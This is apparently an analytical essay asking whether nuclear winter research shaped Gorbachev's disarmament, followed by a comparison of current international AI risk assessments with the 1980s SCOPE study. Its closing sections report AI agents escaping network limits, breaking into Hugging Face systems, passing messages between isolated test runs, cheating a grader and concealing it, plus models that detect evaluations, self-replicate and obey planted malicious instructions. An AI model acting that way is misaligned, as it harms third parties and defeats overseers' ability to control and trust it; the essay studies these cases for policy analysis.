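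Nuclear policy changed more in Moscow than in Washington. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed that all countries abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to von Hippel, the treaty eliminated all 2,611 of the two countries' land-based nuclear missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

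### From Velikhov to the leadership

According to the CIA assessment of December 1984, Velikhov, who had set the Computing Center to work on nuclear winter, said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, until recently chief of the General Staff. The claim rests on Velikhov's word, and he had reason to want to appear influential.

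None of the three still held his post when policy changed. Ogarkov had lost his before the CIA finished writing, and Ustinov died the month it finished. Eduard Shevardnadze replaced Gromyko in 1985. Gromyko kept his seat in the Politburo, the party committee that ran the country, and he supported disarmament. But the historian Vladislav Zubok writes in Boston Review that Gromyko praised the October 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik as a propaganda victory. Ogarkov's successor, Sergei Akhromeyev, mattered more to what followed, but he is not on the CIA's list of people briefed.

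Von Hippel learned only later that Velikhov had also belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust" in 1983 and 1984. Gorbachev had then been in the Politburo's inner circle for a year or two, but the party leader and Ustinov kept the details of nuclear weapons to themselves, so an informal adviser like Velikhov may have been one of his few sources on the subject. Gorbachev therefore probably heard about nuclear winter early, though no published record of such a conversation shows Velikhov using nuclear winter to argue for a policy.

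The CIA had noticed no significant interest from the Soviet military by December 1984. The only sign of interest came at the Boston meeting a month later, when an unnamed Soviet scientist mentioned that military representatives wanted someone to model smaller wars. If the remark is accurate, some officers took the physics seriously but doubted the official line that any nuclear war would freeze the planet. They were asking how small a war would have to be to avoid a global disaster, which is a war planner's question and does not naturally lead to disarmament.

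### The American forecast

The CIA predicted that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet nuclear weapons policy. It reasoned that the evidence was not yet convincing and that Soviet leaders could see the United States was not changing its own forces in response. It also expected Moscow to keep opposing large cuts in its medium and heavy intercontinental missiles. The analysts acknowledged not knowing what Soviet leaders believed in private.

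The CIA saw how awkward it would be for Soviet leaders to believe the theory. Soviet strategy relied on striking early and massively, and the smoke could make such an attack suicidal even if most of the warheads exploded in America. Prevailing winds would carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than they carried Soviet smoke to America. Soviet crops were also less varied and grew in fewer regions. The CIA expected Soviet officials to avoid the problem by demanding a standard of proof that the science could not meet.

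The prediction about missiles failed within two years. Zubok writes that, for the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev authorized a 50% cut in Soviet intercontinental missiles, including the heaviest. The prediction about nuclear winter has not failed, but it was very unlikely to fail because governments rarely change their forces for a single reason.

The CIA's main mistake was to assume that Soviet leaders would keep thinking as they had. Gorbachev had spent his career in farming regions and party administration, had little personal stake in the arsenal, and had enough power to overrule the generals. After a young German pilot landed a light aircraft on Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to force out the defense minister, and courts tried more than 150 officers. By the end of 1988 he had replaced the entire top level of the defense ministry and the General Staff.

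The CIA thought two conditions were necessary for nuclear winter to influence Soviet policy, and neither was met. The climate forecasts grew milder, and Washington changed none of its weapons programs because of them. Soviet policy changed anyway, so if the CIA was right about the conditions, something other than nuclear winter must have caused the change.

The assessment also proposed a test that did not depend on speeches. Soviet civil defense planned for about 30 days of sheltering from fallout, while a ruined harvest would require about a year of food. A large increase in emergency food stocks might therefore be an early sign that senior officials were worried. The test was sensible because stored grain is expensive and has little propaganda value. Neither Zubok nor von Hippel mentions such an increase, but neither was looking for one, so whether it happened remains an open question.

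Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because the government could have wanted more grain in case of a bad harvest and was already committed to civil defense. Goure's first report for the Defense Nuclear Agency found that Soviet commentators insisted the dire predictions reduced neither the value of the civil defense program nor the need to improve it.

### What Gorbachev said afterwards

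Gorbachev's claims about nuclear winter come mainly from two interviews he gave after leaving office. On 23 August 1994 he spoke to Yuri Smirnov, a Russian scientist who was writing about the history of the Soviet atomic project. In the passage Zubok quotes, Smirnov asked how it felt to receive the "nuclear button" in March 1985. Gorbachev answered that he had felt no great drama, because he already knew how much power the country had accumulated. He said a thousandth of it would destroy all living things on Earth, and added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'"

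He did not say which report he meant. If he remembered the timing correctly, it cannot have been the SCOPE assessment, which was still unfinished in March 1985. It was more likely a report from the Moscow modelers or the Committee of Soviet Scientists, written before Stenchikov corrected the tripled absorption.

The figure of one thousandth also suggests that Gorbachev had absorbed the public version of the theory, in an even stronger form, rather than the careful one. By Sagan's count, a thousandth of the two superpowers' combined yield was about 15 Mt. Even the 100 Mt attack on cities in the TTAPS study would not have killed everything alive. But Moiseyev had told Soviet readers in August 1984 that 100 to 150 Mt would ensure "the end of life on earth", according to the CIA. If nuclear winter did influence Gorbachev, he may have been influenced by an exaggeration.

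Gorbachev made the better-known statement on 5 September 2000, when he talked to Salon and a public radio program at a conference in New York. Salon published it two days later in *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). He said that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear winter would be "extremely destructive to all life on Earth", and that this knowledge had strongly moved "people of honor and morality" to act.

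When Gorbachev made this statement, he headed an international environmental organization, and the interviewer had asked whether the environment called for steps as daring as those he had once taken on nuclear weapons. Nuclear winter was an ideal example of politicians listening to scientists' warnings about the planet. This gave him a reason to cite this motive over his others, though the statement may still be true.

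Gorbachev gave different reasons for disarmament depending on what he was asked. Discussing the INF Treaty in The Moscow Times (2012), he compared the missiles in Europe to "holding a gun to our head" and worried that a technical glitch could start a war. He told Der Spiegel (2015) that relations with the West would have stayed at a dead end without nuclear disarmament. When the interviewer pressed him about money, he agreed that the arms race had been a great burden on the economy, then spoke of the danger to humanity and of Chernobyl. These reasons can all be true, but none of the interviews shows how much each one influenced him in 1985.

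Three later accounts make the evidence look broader than it is, since all of them depend on what Gorbachev said about himself. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) states that the theory helped to end the arms race, and quotes the Salon interview for Gorbachev's part in this. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) cites the same interview. In Retro Report's documentary, von Hippel says Gorbachev "has testified" that the findings increased his concern.

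Robock and colleagues also argue that the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 cannot have ended the arms race, because the race had ended by 1990. That is correct, but timing does not rule out the other rival explanations, since the economic troubles, the missiles in Europe and Chernobyl all came before the INF Treaty. Robock and Toon also helped to develop the nuclear winter theory, and the article says that its authors were proud to have played a role, so they are not neutral judges of the theory's influence.

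### What he and his advisers said at the time

The plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 began in the spring of 1985, when Akhromeyev raised the idea with Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, and had a few military experts draft it in secret. The National Security Archive (2016) reconstructed these events from the accounts of officials who took part. The plan did not originate in the nuclear winter findings, although it looks like the decision they were most likely to have shaped, since only a world with almost no weapons would be safe from nuclear winter.

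The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success. If Washington accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and troops. Gorbachev approved the plan in late December for different reasons: he believed Reagan really wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he hoped a bold offer would revive the stalled talks. His approval also trapped his generals into supporting deep cuts they had proposed without expecting to make. The Archive's account does not mention smoke or climate.

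Gorbachev's remarks in the following months show what he was worried about. The quotations come from Zubok's essay, which draws on Politburo notes and the recollections of aides:

- In March 1986 he suggested to the Politburo that "we should just stop being afraid" of Reagan's missile defense program, which he thought the Americans were using to exhaust the Soviet Union.
- In late May, a month after Chernobyl, he told senior diplomats that a world war would be "the absolute evil" and that nobody could win either the war or the arms race.
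- Before Reykjavik, he warned that a new round of the arms race would put unbelievable pressure on the economy, and that "we will lose it, because we are at the limit of our capabilities".

The closest parallel to nuclear winter is an argument he tried out on former president Richard Nixon in 1986. He said a weak country could simply explode all its nuclear weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide for that country and "a slow killing for the adversary". Sagan had made the reverse argument, writing that an attacker would destroy itself even if nobody fired back. In both arguments, the effects of the explosions travel so far that it hardly matters whose territory the weapons explode on.

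But Gorbachev did not mention cold or darkness in the passage that Zubok quotes, and he could have based the same argument on radioactive fallout. He was speaking soon after the Chernobyl reactor spread fallout across Europe, and Zubok presents the argument as a lesson from that accident. Both the accident and the nuclear winter research may have influenced him, but the passage would be much stronger evidence for the research's influence if it dated from before April 1986.

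At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not give up testing missile defenses in space. Back in Moscow, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union must do everything to guarantee "the inevitability of our retaliatory strike" and should not touch defense spending. He was partly reassuring the military, so this may not show what he believed. In private he was less willing to retaliate. During an exercise that simulated an incoming attack, he refused to give the order to fire back and said he would not press the button "even for training purposes". Moral revulsion would explain his refusal as well as the theory of nuclear winter would.

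### Advice that can be traced

Soviet scientists clearly influenced Gorbachev on other subjects, where the evidence is much better. Von Hippel recounts that after the American environmental group put seismic stations beside the test site in Kazakhstan, Gorbachev had Velikhov explain the project to the Politburo, where many members disliked it. When Gorbachev wondered whether to let it go ahead, Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" In July 1986, von Hippel showed Gorbachev a seismic record to prove that instruments in Norway could detect a small explosion in Kazakhstan.

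The access was informal and quick. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a Princeton University oral history, describes von Hippel going to Moscow that April with two foreign politicians who wanted Shevardnadze to extend the halt in testing. Afterwards he visited Velikhov, who greeted him with "Got any ideas?" Von Hippel said he knew people interested in monitoring the test site, and Velikhov immediately proposed inviting them.

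On missile defense, the scientists gave Gorbachev an argument that he could use. Velikhov criticized space weapons in the Washington Post in June 1984, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recalls, and a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin reported that year that the Soviet Union could defeat an American shield far more cheaply than it could copy one. Von Hippel writes that Gorbachev, after hearing from Velikhov and Sagdeev, called missile defense "sheer fantasy" in Time in September 1985. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a memo urging him to stop making nuclear cuts depend on limits to missile defense, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly argued that the American program would collapse by itself. Gorbachev soon separated the two issues, which opened the way to the INF Treaty. (Zubok is less sure of Velikhov's part. The recommendations of his commission on missile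 defense are still unavailable, and indirect evidence suggests that it hedged.)

The scientists also advised on conventional forces. In October 1987 von Hippel and three European specialists wrote to Gorbachev suggesting that both sides cut tanks, aircraft and artillery until neither could launch a surprise invasion. Gorbachev answered a month later that this was close to his own thinking. In December 1988 he announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe.

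Each of these cases has a specific proposal, a date, and a decision that resembles the proposal. For nuclear winter there is only Gorbachev's memory of a report. This may be partly because the finding made nuclear war look worse, as it had in Washington, but did not show whether he should halt tests, give up missiles in Europe or stop worrying about missile defense.

Von Hippel's accounts of the period reflect this difference. In 2013 he mentioned nuclear winter mostly as the subject Kapitsa had discussed on American television. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) credits the two leaders and the antinuclear movements in Europe and America, and leaves out nuclear winter. Von Hippel knew the Soviet scientists who had promoted the idea, so he had good reason to include it if he thought it decisive.

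Research on nuclear winter may have helped more indirectly. It gave Velikhov, Kapitsa and their American colleagues a reason to appear together in Washington in 1983, and some of the same people later arranged the test monitoring. But these contacts had started with missile defense and fusion research, so they would probably have grown without the nuclear winter research.

### Rubinson and the Soviet dissidents

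Historians had mostly judged that nuclear winter failed as a political cause. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, concluded that it had little effect on policy. Rubinson disagrees, arguing that it influenced the American debate and "resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain".

The newest part of Rubinson's case, as described in a review by the historian Knoblauch (2014), concerns the Moscow Trust Group, independent peace activists whom the Soviet authorities harassed. One member, Vladimir Brodsky, used demonstrations to warn people about nuclear winter. The authorities watched him, tried him for "aggravated hooliganism" and imprisoned him. Rubinson says they became alarmed when people used nuclear winter to argue against Soviet weapons as well as American ones. Withholding information about the theory made the government look indifferent to its own people, so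 the theory became a symbol of free speech.

Knoblauch largely accepts Rubinson's argument. His one criticism concerns the American side, where he thinks Rubinson underrates how hard Sagan worked to reach the public through a campus tour, television and a public relations firm. On the Soviet side, he goes further than Rubinson's evidence seems to support. He writes that the activism "truly challenged Soviet policy" and cites the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize as a sign that Brodsky's efforts had some effect. The prize went to an international doctors' group led jointly by Americans and Soviets, while Brodsky was still in prison. It reflects the Nobel committee's views and is little evidence of what influenced decisions in the Kremlin.

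The claim that the government kept nuclear winter from the public is also too strong. The CIA found that Soviet domestic media covered it, usually to show the dangers of nuclear war and to praise Soviet efforts for peace. Soviet citizens could read about nuclear winter, but they could not safely ask why their own country needed so many warheads. Rubinson's point holds in this narrower form. Brodsky's trial shows that officials feared the argument when people outside their control used it, but it does not show that the argument changed their policy.

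Rubinson and Knoblauch are both cautious about nuclear winter's influence on Gorbachev. Knoblauch writes that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter while "some leaders" in the Soviet Union listened, and that it may have given Gorbachev additional reasons to reduce military commitments and help a failing economy. Rubinson lists it among several causes of the Cold War's end, along with human rights, democracy and the fear of mutual destruction. This claim is much easier to defend than Robock and colleagues' version, but it is vague enough that almost any evidence would fit it.

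### Other reasons for the cuts

The missiles in Europe are the simplest explanation for the INF Treaty. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Zubok describes them as the weapons the Kremlin found most threatening. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up the Soviet SS-20 missiles in exchange for the Pershings, and Gorbachev backed them against opponents in the military. The treaty made this trade and defined the missiles it covered by their range. The terms of a treaty meant to prevent nuclear winter would have depended more on how many cities could burn.

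Missile defense better explains why the treaty was delayed than why it was agreed. The Reykjavik summit failed because Gorbachev insisted on limiting missile defense, and the treaty became possible once he dropped that condition. Fear of an expensive new arms race still pushed him toward disarmament in general. But Soviet designers had calculated that countermeasures would cost only about a tenth as much as the American program, so disarmament was not his only way to avoid bankrupting the country.

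Economic strain explains the overall direction of Soviet policy better than its timing. Gorbachev wanted to reform the economy from the start, and he could not do so while matching every American weapon. But Zubok dates the serious budget crisis to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. He thinks the reform program and the almost utopian beliefs that came with it mattered far more than the shortage of money.

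Chernobyl came too late to explain the halt in testing or the January 1986 plan, but it clearly changed the mood. Shevardnadze said it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Zubok argues that Gorbachev had seen disarmament mainly as a way to improve relations with the West and make room for reform, and that after the accident it became a moral aim in itself. As in the nuclear winter forecasts, the harm spread far from its source and crossed borders. But Soviet officials had to move whole towns after Chernobyl, and nobody could dismiss the accident as the output of a weak computer model.

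Soviet leaders already believed that nuclear war would be a disaster before the nuclear winter research. The CIA noted that they had been saying so in public for more than 20 years. According to Zubok, the Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win such a war, even while it kept building weapons. When Gorbachev signed a statement to that effect with Reagan in November 1985, one of Reagan's advisers took it for a major reversal, but it had long been Soviet policy. A finding that confirms what people already accept can make them feel more strongly about it, but it can do less to change their minds.

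Peace movements probably influenced Gorbachev more than the climate forecasts did. He shaped his policies partly to win the support of Western scientists and campaigners. Zubok quotes the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who credits these campaigners with the idea for the test moratorium and especially with its long extension. Nuclear winter was one of their arguments, so the forecasts may have influenced Gorbachev partly through them.

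The later cuts in long-range weapons can also be explained by superpower competition. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article on the START talks, argues that the United States used those talks to tip the nuclear balance in its favor. In 1980 the Soviet Union kept an estimated 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in silos that accurate American warheads could destroy. The United States kept only 24% on land and half on submarines, which are much harder to find. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit American accuracy and missile defense so that they could still retaliate after a first strike. Their fear of a first strike seems inconsistent with a firm belief in nuclear winter, which was supposed to make such a strike suicidal. But Soviet planners may have doubted that the Americans believed in nuclear winter.

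The size of the cuts also does not suggest that anyone was aiming for a climate threshold. In 1985 the United States had about 12,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 10,000, according to von Hippel's 2026 article. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each country 6,000, or 12,000 together, six times the top of Sagan's range of 500 to 2,000.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The best evidence would be a dated document from before Chernobyl in which Gorbachev or a close adviser used the climate forecasts to argue for a particular step. It might be among Velikhov's briefing papers or the notes of Politburo meetings, or it might be the report that Gorbachev remembered. The Gorbachev Foundation has published some of the Politburo notes in its monthly chronicles, including the one for January 1986, *Январь 1986 года*, and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev kept a diary. An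 objection from a general who had to answer the climate argument in a closed meeting would be much stronger evidence than a passing mention in a speech, which would count for little because Soviet spokesmen were repeating the theory everywhere by then.

Historians could also look for decisions that make sense only if Soviet leaders believed the theory. The missile cuts don't show that they did, because the leaders also wanted better relations with the West and a stronger economy, and they feared the Pershings. Better evidence would be a year's supply of emergency food, orders to spare oil refineries and city centres, or a classified Soviet study of how much smoke the country's own war plan would produce. The CIA expected military planners to want such a study, but as of 1984 it had found no secret research of this kind.

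The milder forecasts of 1985 and 1986 also help test whether nuclear winter was a main reason for disarmament or mainly a useful argument for it. If it was a main reason, someone in the leadership should have asked whether the case had weakened, even if they concluded that a ruined harvest was bad enough. Nobody would have needed to ask if it was mainly a useful argument. Velikhov continued to predict cooling of up to 50 °C after Stenchikov's correction, which fits the second possibility, but he was speaking to newspaper readers, and what he told Gorbachev in private is still unknown.

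## How today's joint assessments of AI risk compare with SCOPE-ENUWAR

SCOPE put off its nuclear winter study until both Americans and Soviets agreed to take part. The organizers of today's main assessments of AI risk have gone ahead without the backing of the United States, one of the two leading AI powers. China nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 and voted to appoint the members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The United States nominated nobody for the report and voted against the panel. American scientists still contribute to both, and some also meet Chinese colleagues at unofficial gatherings.

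The two assessments follow rules much like SCOPE's. They differ most from it in how much of the evidence a doubtful rival could check.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the best-known AI researchers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries nominated advisers, as did the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The United States supported the first edition, in 2025, but declined to support the second.

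The nominees comment on drafts written by a separate team of more than 30 people, most of whom work in North America or Europe. Two of the 24 senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the draft. No company from mainland China reviewed it, although Chinese companies make some of the models the report discusses. The British government's AI Security Institute and Bengio's institute in Quebec provide the secretariat.

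The report's account of how it was made describes no formal process for dissent. Bengio has final responsibility, and the writers accept comments "where appropriate". The introduction acknowledges that contributors differ on some points, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. Readers therefore can't tell whether the Chinese nominee objected to anything. SCOPE also claimed only a general consensus, but its steering committee, which included a Soviet member, signed the foreword.

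The report's discussion of catastrophe concentrates on "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet operate this way, but were improving in relevant abilities such as working on their own. They also warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability. The evidence they reviewed dates from before December 2025.

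### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General was to choose candidates after an open call, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed his 40 nominees for three years, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, and quotes an American diplomat calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

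Despite the objection, the panel has two American members, as well as two Chinese and one Russian, all serving in a personal capacity. The United States also took part in the July dialogue among governments in Geneva that the panel was set up to inform. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that a White House science adviser spoke there, mostly about adoption and economic growth.

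The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took about three months to produce a preliminary report for that meeting. Its members wrote the report with drafting help from UN staff. The text represents their "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, helped pay for the work.

The panel warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act toward goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, carried a similar warning from Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Soviet media covered nuclear winter just as readily, so this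 coverage is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

The panel's latest text, a September 2026 brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines how AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping those agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control. It noted that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate.

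The tone has changed since February partly because the definition has changed. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. This is a lower bar than the February definition, which required that people have no clear path to regain control. An incident that people eventually ended could meet the September definition but not the February one. The release also warns that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is stronger language than the panel's refusal to predict what will happen.

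### The unofficial dialogues

The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists who are not appointed by any government. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Yao and Bengio have signed statements from the dialogues, and so has Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI.

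These scientists recommend policy, which the two official bodies are not allowed to do. In Beijing they proposed red lines that AI developers should not cross. In Venice, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they urged states to set up AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, and fund research on how to verify claims about safety. In Shanghai they discussed misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

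The meetings resemble the one at Erice in 1983, where Velikhov and Teller signed an agreement that bound neither government. They have the same weakness as evidence, because scientists who disagree with a statement can decline to sign it, and readers never learn how many did. Their main value may be the personal contacts they create. Velikhov's contacts with American physicists proved more useful for monitoring nuclear tests than for the climate research that had helped bring them together.

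### The designs compared

Few writers seem to have compared these bodies with the nuclear winter assessments. The UN panel's brief draws on aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity for ways to manage risk. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, compares the panel with scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These are good precedents for organizing scientific advice, but engineers can study past air crashes and climatologists can measure warming. SCOPE's scientists had to judge a catastrophe that nobody had seen, while their governments were preparing to fight each other. In these respects, their position was closer to that of AI researchers today.

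| | SCOPE-ENUWAR | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | An international federation of scientists | Governments at the 2023 summit | The UN General Assembly |
| The two rivals | Both countries' academies took part | China nominated an adviser, the United States did not | China voted for it, the United States against |
| Lead authors | 11, none of them Soviet | A team of more than 30, mostly in the West | 40 members, two of them Chinese and two American |
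| Support | Academies and American foundations | A British government institute and a Quebec research institute | Three governments and a private fund |
| Policy advice | None explicitly | No specific recommendations | "Non-prescriptive" |
| Uncertainty | Ranges without probabilities | Forecasts and four scenarios | Lists of what is unknown, no probability of catastrophe |

The UN panel improves on SCOPE in authorship, since its Chinese members are full authors of its report. The Safety Report is closer to SCOPE's arrangement, with people in the West doing most of the writing and a wider group reviewing it.

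Official backing affects how governments use an assessment more than it affects the science. The Soviet Academy's participation made it hard for the Soviet government to dismiss SCOPE's report as American. Today the US government could more easily dismiss the findings on AI risk as foreign, although American companies built many of the systems assessed and American scientists contributed to the assessment.

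The UN panel's founding resolution also confines it to civilian AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or any military use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. SCOPE avoided giving advice about weapons, but its whole subject was their effects. Leaving out military AI probably made the panel easier to create, but it also excludes the uses that rival governments are most likely to fear from each other.

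SCOPE handled uncertainty by estimating the effects of a given mass of smoke and leaving readers to decide how much smoke a war would make. Neither AI body can do the same, because AI has no comparable quantity. The nearest may be the length of the tasks that an AI agent can complete. One study that the UN panel cites found that this length has doubled every four to seven months for certain software work. But nobody can say how much harm would follow from an agent that works for a week instead of a day. The Safety Report's four scenarios, which run from stagnation to accelerating progress, describe how capable AI might become by 2030, but not how much harm would result.

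The two AI assessments also overlap too much to confirm each other. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel's report cites the Safety Report several times, including for its claim that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Like the assessments of the 1980s, which were linked by Turco, Crutzen and Ackerman, the two reports are closer to one judgment than to two independent ones.

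### What an outsider can rerun today

In 1983 the Moscow modelers could rerun the climate part of the American forecast with published figures and a borrowed model. Western modelers could then find the Soviet mistake in the same way, and neither side had to trust the other. The rerun could not test the amount of smoke, which both sides took from the same estimates. Similarly, in AI research a rival may be able to repeat a test on a finished model but be unable to check how the developer made it or why it behaves as it does.

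An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. The UN panel distinguishes four cases, which allow progressively more:

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can repeat |
|---|---|
| No weights, only use of the model through the company's servers | Questions and tasks, for as long as the company offers that version |
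| The final weights ("open-weight") | Any published test, on the outsider's own computers |
| The weights and some of the training materials ("open-source") | The same tests, and parts of the training |
| The whole process of development | In principle everything, including the training |

Full openness is rare, and most of the strongest models are in the first row. The UN panel found that the companies behind these models largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. In the 1980s, American scientists could not get data on nuclear tests from the Soviet state, whereas today a Chinese scientist and an American official may both be waiting for data from the same company in California.

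Computing power is a smaller obstacle between the United States and China than it was between Soviet and American climate modelers. The UN panel puts 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. The Soviet modelers' computer was much further behind its American counterpart, and they still produced a result. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most countries can't afford, though China can. But a Chinese laboratory lacks the American company's training data and methods, so it could not train the same model.

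Even an AI test that outsiders can run is harder to trust than a climate calculation, for two reasons that don't apply to the physics of smoke.

One difference is that publishing an AI test can spoil it, because later models may be trained on the questions and answers and score well from memory. Researchers therefore keep more of their tests private, as the UN panel notes, so rivals cannot rerun them. Nuclear winter researchers did not have this problem, because publishing the optical depth of smoke did not change how smoke absorbs light.

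Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it. If a model hides a dangerous ability whenever it detects an evaluation, American and Chinese testers could both run the evaluation correctly and get the same reassuring but wrong result. Their agreement would be no better as evidence than the 1983 agreement on the amount of smoke. Researchers are trying to get around this by examining a model's internal activity while it answers, for example to detect whether it is being honest. But this requires the model's weights, or deeper access than companies usually give.

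### Open-weight models as common ground

Rivals can check each other best on open-weight models, and each side has tested the other's. In late 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two models agent tools and told them to copy themselves onto a computer. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

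Both teams had motives that a rival might distrust. The American government was warning customers away from DeepSeek, and a dramatic result brought the Fudan team attention. But anyone with enough hardware can download Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models and try similar experiments. Because the Fudan researchers told the models to copy themselves, a successful rerun would confirm only that the models could do so, not that they would do so uninstructed.

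Government institutes have practiced testing AI models together, though without China. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot on a larger version of Llama. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up, rather than catastrophic risks. They wanted to learn how to get comparable results, much as climate modelers had needed to use standard amounts of smoke before they could tell whether their models disagreed.

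Open models also show outsiders roughly what the strongest closed models could do a few months earlier. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that experts widely consider open models three to six months behind. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, an open model could handle tasks about a third to three-quarters as long as the best closed model could. So a rival who doubts an American claim about what AI can do might be able to test a comparable model within half a year.

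The delay matters more for behavior than for abilities. Two models that are equally skilled at hacking may differ greatly in their tendency to deceive users, because that tendency depends on training that the developers keep private. Finding that an open model behaves well would therefore not refute a report that a closed model behaved badly.

Openness also carries a risk that the climate modelers did not face, because open-weight AI models can be used to hurt people. Weapons officials worried that Aleksandrov was learning too much about American supercomputers, but the climate models themselves were harmless. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that nobody can monitor what they do with it. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed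 a letter urging the US government not to ban such models. A ban would make American models harder to misuse, but it would also take away the American models that foreign scientists can examine most thoroughly.

### A finding that outsiders cannot repeat

The attack on Hugging Face is the most important evidence in the UN panel's latest text, and it shows how much a rival cannot access. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated a program that graded them, and tried to hide the cheating. No person directed the individual steps, and according to Perrigo, OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

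The panel's main sources for what happened were disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. These were better evidence than one company's account alone. Hugging Face, the victim, had records of what the agents did on its own systems and could contradict OpenAI about that, but it could say much less about how OpenAI had trained the agents.

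Experts now argue about the training. The panel treats the incident mainly as evidence of misaligned goals. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system worked as built. They argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also object to reading the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, because a language model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the situation.

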